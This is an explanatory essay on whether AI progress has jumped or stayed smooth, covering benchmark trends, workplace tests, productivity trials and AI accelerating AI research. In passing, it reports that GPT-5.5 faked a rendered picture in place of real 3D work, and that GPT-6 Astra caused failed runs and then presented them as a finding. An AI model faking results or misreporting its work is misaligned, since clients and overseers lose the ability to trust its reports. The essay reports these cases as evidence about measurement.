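Todd thinks the most plausible explanations are chance, catching up and a larger model. Opus 4.7's return to trend also counts somewhat against a lasting speed-up, though nine days was too short for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to Opus 4.7.

Catching up matters most for Christiano's argument, because he was writing about the whole field, and one company can jump without the field doing so. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May 2026, estimates that Mythos Preview would have scored between 160 and 162 on the public index, which puts it one or two months ahead of the trend for all companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 158.6 a month before Mythos Preview was announced, so a slightly worse model did come first, though from a different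 company. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 two weeks after the announcement.

*How good is Mythos?* also describes how a flawed test can make progress appear to jump. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, the best scores had hardly changed for nearly a year. Then Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent, about ten months ahead of the trend. But OpenAI had already found serious faults in at least 16 per cent of the problems, including tests that reject correct solutions. To score so high, Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the faulty problems. It may have memorised some solutions from its training data, although Anthropic argues that memorisation isn't the main reason for the improvement.

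### The dispute over cybersecurity

People disagreed most about whether Mythos Preview was a jump in cybersecurity skills. *How good is Mythos?* combined the results of several benchmarks and put the model only 0.75 months ahead of the trend, or 2.6 months at the optimistic end of its range. A month later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into one score and put Mythos Preview 7 months ahead, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead.

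Epoch AI gives two reasons why earlier comparisons had found so little difference. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Models were also already close to the highest possible score on many of the benchmarks. Harder benchmarks, which left more room for differences to show, came out later.

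*How good is Mythos?* takes the median across benchmarks, which may have contributed. Suppose a model is ten months ahead on three hard tests, but can show a lead of only one month on six easier ones because scores on those are already close to the maximum. The median lead is one month, and it would still be one month if the lead on the hard tests were three years.

Epoch AI's estimate is probably the better one, because it uses the April version and harder tests. But its score mainly reflects one kind of cybersecurity work, and Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in other kinds. A seven-month jump in one area also fits easily with a jump of one or two months overall. How far this case counts against Christiano's view depends on how much Anthropic was training for cybersecurity.

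### From 5 to 98 per cent in mathematics

Scores on FrontierMath rose much more abruptly than the ECI. This benchmark consists of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). OpenAI describes the test as saturated.

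Steady progress can produce a rise like this because test scores follow an S-curve. If the odds of solving a problem grew by about 60 per cent every month, the score would rise from 5 per cent to about half in six months and reach 97.6 per cent after fourteen months.

This is still faster than the ECI trend would imply. The trend rose by about 16.5 points over the same fourteen months. For that gain to lift Tier 4 scores from 5 to 97.6 per cent, Tier 4 would need a slope of about 0.40, compared with 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. So either Tier 4 separates models unusually sharply or AI has improved faster at mathematics than in general. The revision may also have raised scores, since no model can score 97 per cent on a test with many faulty questions.

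According to Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2 per cent to 24 per cent. By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7 per cent. One model therefore multiplied the odds of solving a problem by about 15, while all the progress over the following year only about doubled them. The first jump may look bigger than it was if OpenAI let o3 use much more computing power than earlier models had. Still, developers were deliberately training models in mathematics, and it is hard to call the improvement smooth.

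How much AI progress has jumped depends on how broadly it is measured. The ECI has had one clear jump since GPT-4, equal to between ten months and two years of earlier progress. Single skills have had larger or more frequent jumps. This is roughly what Christiano predicts for the field as a whole, but someone who relies on AI for one skill can't count on steady improvement.

### Forecasts based on a constant rate

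If progress had continued at a constant rate, extending past trends would have given good forecasts, but people who did this mostly guessed too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, while the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she said her forecasts for software already seemed much too conservative, because METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR's 95 per cent interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so she didn't take the exact number literally.

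Todd made the same kind of mistake. In March 2025 he extrapolated the trend to the end of 2026, and his projections included a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath. Models had reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

The following month, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd compared many people's forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen within six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

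Other forecasts were more accurate, or predicted too much progress. In Epoch AI's review, the median forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, at 40 per cent, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI becoming vastly more capable than people during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. By July 2026 they had raised their estimate to about 75 per cent.

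These errors don't by themselves show that progress jumped. Extending a trend measured partly before 2024 gives too low a forecast if the rate then doubles, even if progress is smooth afterwards. Forecasts of percentage scores can also be far off in the steep middle of the S-curve. But the errors in forecasts that assumed the old rate would continue are further evidence that the rate changed.

### Models released since September 2026

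Epoch AI's September trend uses scores from the start of that month, so it doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or anything newer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its overall index and scored 7 points higher as a coding agent than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. That index has no established yearly rate to compare the gain with, but the tie at the top suggests that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had pulled far ahead. However, METR thinks Anthropic has sped up. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had up to October 2025, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

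If the ECI trend has continued, a record-setting model released in mid-November should score about 168, with a 90 per cent interval from 165 to 174. If the whole field had instead doubled its pace at the start of September, the expected score would be about 171, still well inside that interval. At double the pace, scores would take five or six months to rise above the range that the old trend allows.

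## Whether usefulness at work has followed test scores

Christiano's claim is about useful work. A better test score brings more of it only if a lack of that skill was holding the work back. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of a job and does it in almost no time, while a person does the rest at the old pace. The job then takes 1 − *s* of the time it used to, so

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *s*)

If AI does 50 per cent of a job, the job goes twice as fast. At 90 per cent it goes 10 times as fast, and at 99 per cent 100 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

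Take a clerk whose day consists of ten tasks of equal length, and an AI that masters one more of them every year.

| Year | Tasks left for the clerk | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | No longer limited by the clerk |

The AI improves at a constant rate, but the job's speed doubles in the ninth year alone, as it did over the first five years combined. If the AI can't learn the last task until year 20, the job stays at ten times its original speed for eleven years, however good the AI gets at the other nine tasks.

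The change in usefulness would be more abrupt if the AI improved evenly at all ten tasks. If it became good enough at all of them in year 8, it would do none of the clerk's job in year 7 and all of it a year later. An AI with uneven skills would take over the tasks one at a time.

The formula leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work. If checking takes a tenth as long as the job used to, the job can't go more than ten times as fast. Work that the AI doesn't speed up limits the gain in the same way. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25 to 35 per cent of the work of producing software, so even instant coding would make the whole job only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

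### Bottlenecks and lurches

Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers who introduced the idea of a jagged frontier, gives an example of this problem in *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay on the site One Useful Thing. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, each of which pools all the good medical studies on a question. This took two days instead of the usual work-years, about twelve in total, and the model was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email a study's authors for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle those cases, which accounted for less than 1 per cent of the errors.

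Even a few exceptions can eliminate most of the speedup. Twelve work-years is about 3,000 working days. If a person had to spend 30 days on the exceptions, the reviews would be done about 94 times as fast, compared with 1,500 times if nobody had to step in.

Some bottlenecks don't depend on what AI can do. If AI finds ten times as many promising drugs, each one still needs a trial with patients, and recruiting and monitoring those patients takes as long as before.

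Mollick takes the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for the one problem that holds back a whole technical system. Developers tend to concentrate on such problems, and when they solve one, everything it was holding back improves at once. For over a year, models could condense a report into slides, but they had to draw the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Then Google released an image generator that could draw a whole slide, with legible text, as a single picture. Mollick expects many more "lurches" like this, and recommends watching the bottlenecks instead of the benchmarks.

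Lurches can be consistent with Christiano's view. People could already get duller slides from Claude and ChatGPT, so a slightly worse product did come first. Lurches in different jobs can also average out, as sudden gains in separate skills can. They are a bigger problem for his view if many jobs share a bottleneck. Mollick's main candidate is memory, since current models don't permanently learn from their work. A good fix might make AI much more useful in thousands of jobs in the same year.

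### Tests built from paid work

Several benchmarks now use tasks that resemble paid work. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared three of them in February.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | Banking, consulting and law | Mostly design, video and other visual work |
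| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Marking | Experts compare the result with a professional's | An AI applies a rubric | Experts compare the result with a professional's |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

In the same month, the best AI matched or beat professionals on about three-quarters of one set of tasks and 4 per cent of another. OpenAI built GDPval from occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American output. Its tasks are unusually tidy because the model receives everything it needs at the start, has no colleagues to consult and never hears back from the client. APEX-Agents is messier because the model has to find the relevant documents among files from unrelated projects. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI that scored very highly on these tests would change jobs rather than replace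 them, with workers handing over more tasks and spending more time planning and checking.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do, at an average price of about $600. The projects cover 23 kinds of freelance work, from architecture to game development, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An AI's score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

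The best score on the index was 2.5 per cent when it came out in 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised it to 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 8.3 per cent. More time and better resources explain some of the rise. The first models had one hour and little useful software, while the later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount.

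A score of 15.8 per cent still means failure on most projects, but the odds of success rose about sevenfold in less than a year. Another sevenfold rise would take the score to about 58 per cent.

The index also casts doubt on using time horizons to predict usefulness outside software. Models were no worse at projects that had taken the freelancers longer. They needed only minutes for some digital art that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

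In *GDPx* (November 2026), Kan, Megalaa and Patel introduced a test covering fields where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design, law and financial trading. The best model scored 12 per cent. The researchers meant the test to be very hard, so the score doesn't show what share of ordinary work in those fields AI can do.

### When people judge the whole result

Most benchmarks rely on automatic marking, which can make AI look more useful than it is. METR found that agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole than when it used automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still be so badly organised that it is hard to maintain.

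The Center for AI Safety saw something similar when it tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It set the judge's strictness so that the verdicts on earlier models matched the human average of 3.3 per cent, then gave the judge work from two newer models.

| Model | Success rate according to people | Success rate according to the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

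According to the AI judge, success had risen more than fivefold, when it had roughly doubled. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. It made a crude model and used an image generator to fake a good picture. The judge would have had to open the 3D file and look around to notice, and current models are bad at using that kind of software. A developer who trained a model with this judge would reward the model for faking pictures.

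Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work by giving six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the standards that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. OpenAI had recently reported a score of 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3.

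Hong and colleagues count 65 per cent as a failure, because a manager would have sent back or rejected every piece of work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models in the experiment. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment.

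The researchers had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Leaving the task out of the average makes AI look a little less useful than it is. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, and found that none met the standard for employees.

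### Trials with programmers

A controlled trial can measure how much time AI saves after counting the time people spend instructing it and correcting its mistakes. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR chose at random which tasks the programmers could use AI for, and those tasks took 19 per cent longer. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the study's summary.

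METR began a second trial that August with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reported in February that, with AI, the ten returning programmers took 18 per cent less time and the newcomers 4 per cent less. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the ranges of uncertainty run from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning programmers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the newcomers.

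METR doesn't trust these figures much, and thinks the real savings were probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

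Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the time saving it measures. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take 10 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI but 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16 per cent. If the programmer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI sped up work by 6 per cent overall, by 12 per cent on tasks where the programmers had predicted a large time saving, and by 25 per cent for the programmer it helped most. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running, so hours per task may no longer be a good measure of how much time AI saves them.

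### Revenue, profit and daily use

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most people expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but according to Todd they had reached $100 billion by July. The fast-moving *AI 2027* scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Customers probably wouldn't spend this much on something that hardly helped, though they may be paying partly in the hope of future benefits.

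The benefits are less evident in companies' profits. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's August 2026 survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that workers were benefiting from AI more than their employers were. About 80 per cent of those who used AI said it made them more productive, but only 37 per cent of respondents said it had contributed to their company's profit, the same as a year earlier (ZDNet Korea, 2026). The 37 per cent includes companies where the effect was tiny, so the effect could have grown at those companies without changing the figure. But AI doesn't seem to have begun contributing to profit at many more companies.

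Estimates of how many people use AI vary even more because they measure different things, as Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026*. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business. In payment data from the financial technology company Ramp, 55.9 per cent of American businesses bought an AI product in September 2026. Gallup reported in November that 16 per cent of US employees used AI every day. These figures can all be right. If ten people in a company of 1,000 use AI daily, the company counts as a user even though only 1 per cent of its staff use AI every day.

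The bottleneck formula helps explain why AI hasn't yet had a large effect on the economy. Todd reports that people used AI to help with 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025. If those tasks were of average length and AI had done all of them instantly, work would have gone 6 per cent faster. AI only assisted with them, so the gain was probably much smaller. We can't yet learn much from Christiano's test, which is based on doublings of world output.

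### Slow adoption or too little capability

AI might have had little economic effect because people are slow to use it, or because it can't yet do the work. Tests such as the Remote Labor Index help to separate these explanations, because their results don't depend on how quickly people adopt AI. Even with plenty of time and the right software, Fable 5 failed at 84 per cent of the projects. At least in that kind of work, lack of capability was a serious obstacle in mid-2026.

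Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asked why people still wrote their own emails when models could do hour-long tasks half the time. Two of the reasons Ho gave were that the tasks used to measure time horizons mostly come from software, and that succeeding half the time isn't good enough for most purposes. Ho roughly estimated that a model with a one-hour horizon would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of less than a minute. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon gives about seven minutes.

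Ho's remaining reason was that models lack context, which Toner also emphasises. For example, a model can't write an email following up on a conversation unless it knows what people said. Even a cleverer model would need someone to record the conversation and share it, which raises privacy and security problems. It is hard to say whether this counts as slow adoption or a lack of capability.

There is also some evidence of slow adoption. In McKinsey's survey, the share of respondents from large organisations who said they were scaling up their use of AI agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, while among smaller organisations it stayed at 22 per cent. Both can buy the same models, so the models' abilities can't fully explain the difference, although large organisations may have more work that suits agents. But people can adopt AI very quickly when they think it helps, and some of METR's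 programmers turned down $50 an hour rather than work without it.

The capabilities that AI lacks have also changed. In November 2026, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, described asking Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take him at most 20 minutes a month. The model considered 22 ideas, then read public records from 201 local governments to produce sample issues of a newsletter for equipment salespeople. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by the plan if it had come from a team of business students, but he stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business. Fable also turned a famously hard 1941 literature course into a website. The first version was accurate but very boring. Fable could fix such problems within minutes, but didn't notice them until Mollick complained. Simple errors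 had become rare, and the model was now limited mainly by its taste and judgment.

### Two readings of 2025

At the end of 2025, some people thought that AI models had become far more impressive that year without becoming much more useful, because they had improved mainly at what developers trained them to do. Many programmers said this didn't match their experience at all. A year earlier they had typed most of their code themselves, but now they described what they wanted, ran the result and asked for changes.

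Both views could be right, because AI can improve steadily for years before using it becomes faster than working by hand. Suppose a task takes four hours by hand, and with AI it takes six hours in the first year, five in the second, four in the third and three in the fourth. The AI improves by the same amount every year but saves no time until the fourth. In 2025, AI may have begun to save time in programming but not in most other work. METR's trials are consistent with this, since AI slowed experienced programmers down early that year and had probably begun to speed them up by the end.

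The first trial is also a reason for caution about programmers' own accounts, since its participants thought they were working faster when they were slower. Their later refusal to give up AI is better evidence, though one of them said they just really liked using it.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in less than a year, even though the index consists mostly of visual work that no program can mark. This gives some reason to doubt that programming is a special case, and that work which is harder to check will stay below the threshold for a long time.

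## What happens when AI improves AI

AI research is valuable work, so a company that optimises its models for usefulness will also make them better at AI research. Better models then help to build the next ones. Progress could therefore accelerate even if Christiano is right about everything else. Even if developers found every valuable change early and no skill ever improved suddenly, the pace could keep rising because each improvement would speed up the search for the next.

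The term for AI improving AI is *recursive self-improvement*, but people disagree on what it covers. Two METR researchers list the competing definitions in a July note (METR, 2026). Some people mean any feedback from AI models into building better ones, which has existed for years. Others mean feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or AI that improves itself with no human help.

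### A simple model of feedback

Suppose the rate of progress depends on how capable AI already is:

rate of progress = *k* × *C*^*r*

Here *C* is capability, *k* is a constant, and *r* is the strength of the feedback. If *r* is 0, capability does not affect the pace of progress, so growth is linear. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the pace, and growth is exponential. If *r* is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the pace, and the equation gives an infinite value at a finite date. In the table, all three cases start at the same capability and pace, with *k* at 0.1 a year.

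| Year | *r* = 0 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 100 |

Capability couldn't actually become infinite, because chips, electricity or something else would run out at some point. But even in the last column, capability doesn't jump; it passes through every level on the way up. Christiano forecast the same shape for world output. People would, however, get less warning before each tenfold increase. Going from 1 to 10 takes nine years, and going from 10 to 100 takes less than eleven months.

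The value of *r* depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, the middle column becomes a straight line. The last column still goes to infinity in year 10, so feedback that strong is visible even after a change of scale.

AI's help with research pushes *r* up, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas pushes it down. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the second effect has been much stronger in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady growth has needed more and more researchers. AI's inputs have also been growing, so faster progress doesn't show that the feedback could sustain itself. They therefore ask whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of researchers and computing power stayed fixed.

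### Mediocre self-improvement and chain reactions

In 2018 Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. On his view, the mediocre AI will already have sped up AI progress by the time the better AI arrives, and people will have seen AI improve itself.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 with the example of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits can cause others to split. If 1,000 atoms split in a pile of uranium and each causes 0.999 more to split on average, the reaction has died out after 10,000 generations. If each causes 1.001 more, about 22 million atoms split in the 10,000th generation. The two piles are almost identical, but only the second is critical, meaning it can sustain its reaction and work as a reactor. Yudkowsky grants that a nearly critical pile existed before the first critical one, but only about an hour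 before.

He also sketched how this might go in AI. A company tries a model on a dozen minor experiments, where it helps a little. The company then sets the next version to work on improving itself, likes the result, and gives it ten times as much computing power. The earlier version was a precursor, but it gave hardly any warning. (He offered this as one possibility among many.)

The arithmetic of the chain reaction also supports Christiano's view, though. After one generation the two piles differ by only two atoms in a thousand. Neutrons go through thousands of generations very quickly, but a generation of AI models takes months. At two generations a year, 10,000 generations would take 5,000 years, so it would hardly matter whether AI's number was 0.999 or 1.001. A jump from 0.9 to 2 between one model and the next would matter a great deal.

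Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works this out for AI using a "reproduction number", which compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder the next improvement has become. When this number is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one generation of models to the next, and below 1 they fade. If you ignore the delay between generations, this threshold is the same as *r* = 1 in the simple model.

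Burtsev finds that growth speeds up smoothly as the number passes 1, so at first it may look like ordinary acceleration. Progress can also be very fast below 1 if a company is spending a lot. A graph of benchmark scores therefore can't show whether the number has passed 1.

The delay between generations also limits how fast improvements can compound. If the reproduction number is 2 and a new generation takes six months, the effects of an improvement can't double faster than every six months, however much computing power the company has. Yudkowsky's scenario requires either a much shorter cycle or a very large reproduction number.

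Two companies can also cross the threshold together when neither would alone. Suppose each improvement at either company leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at its rival, which copies what it can. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 more in total, which is above the threshold of 1.

### From lines of code to faster research

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI helps them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to its software as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of that code, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

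Writing eight times as much code produces much less than eight times as much research, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the real gain. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, then under a standard economic formula their output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The estimate hardly changes under different assumptions about how far extra code can substitute for other work.

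Each line of the new code may also be less valuable. In METR's first trial with programmers, those who used AI wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines per task, though this figure is very uncertain. People also ask AI for things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Some may also write more code because it has become more fun. Kwa's central estimate is that researchers get about 2.5 times as much done.

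Research also needs computing power for experiments, which AI models can't produce by writing code. Kwa cites a rough formula in which the speed of research is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power of 0.55. On that formula, a 2.5-fold increase in researchers' output makes research about 1.7 times as fast. The original factor of eight has therefore fallen to about 1.7, and several of the steps in between are guesses.

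### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR took a more direct approach and measured how fast the models were improving. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025.

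In the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the pace had risen 1.9-fold (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Christiano's claim is about the whole field, so 1.4 may be the more relevant number.

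METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. If progress became 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. That matches the figure from Kwa's method, but the two estimates measure different things at different times, so I wouldn't give the match much weight.

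Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. Anthropic redacted evidence that it said could help other developers speed up. METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's systems and unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

A doubled pace could simply mean that progress follows a steeper straight line, as it did after the first reasoning models. Runaway progress requires the pace to keep rising. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the released models alone could be read as showing a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, but not once the unreleased models are included. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to a further speed-up over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too.

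Some well-informed people had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The warning signs were also unclear at the time. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

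### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the feedback would have to be for each gain in AI capability to produce another at least as large. In their calculation, a model that is one ECI point better raises the company's research effort by some percentage. In the long run, training methods become more efficient by about the same percentage, because research effort and efficiency have both been roughly tripling every year. Each 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points, so the better model must raise research effort by about 15 per cent to produce another one-point gain.

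They estimated how much each point has been worth from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI had made them about four times as productive. The best models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. The staff probably overestimated their gain, and research effort includes computing power as well as people, so the true figure is probably lower. With the 1.7-fold speed-up derived from Kwa's estimate, each point would be worth only about 3 per cent.

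But these are averages, and the benefit of each point seems to be growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19 per cent, which is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and don't rule out such acceleration in the near future.

They also describe how acceleration could start and then fade. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million. Making it ten times cheaper again saves only another $4.5 million. Progress would surge and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process.

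### Uneven researchers

AI is already much better at some parts of AI research than at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that when staff gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 per cent of them unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

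Researchers find the agents worth using. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. But in September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) warned that overall progress would probably be slower than its measures of research activity suggested, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

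Anthropic's figures show a similar contrast. In one of its tests, a model rewrites a small training program to make it run faster, and the result can be scored by timing the program. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Choosing what to try next is harder to assess. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's better 64 per cent of the time. This is a far smaller improvement, and the test favoured the models because Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly.

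### Whether automated research would even out AI's skills

Toner describes a common argument that unevenness will disappear once AI can do AI research, because AI will then fix whatever it is bad at. How well AI can fix a weak skill probably depends on why the skill is weak.

Some skills are weak because developers haven't worked on them yet. A developer may know how to build practice tasks for tax accounting but have no staff to spare. Automated researchers would remove that shortage and could work on hundreds of neglected skills at once.

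Other skills are weak because nobody can tell good work from bad quickly enough. An automated researcher could invent many ways to train a model in business strategy, but it would still have to wait years to find out which worked.

An Anthropic experiment shows how much the results of automated research depend on the measure. The company gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. The agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

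Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that, in the near term, a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in "narrow" abilities such as programming and mathematics than in the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. The feedback requires only that AI gets better at improving AI. If this narrow acceleration happened, AI would become more uneven for a time, with breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields. The evidence so far can't rule this out, because the speed-ups that METR and Epoch AI measured are mostly in work that is easy to check.

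There are two good replies. Anthropic suggests that research judgment may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. The second reply is that narrow research could produce a broad discovery. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a method that lets a model learn from very little data while doing a job. Such a model could learn a university's unwritten rules much as a new employee does, without anyone first building a practice version of the university.
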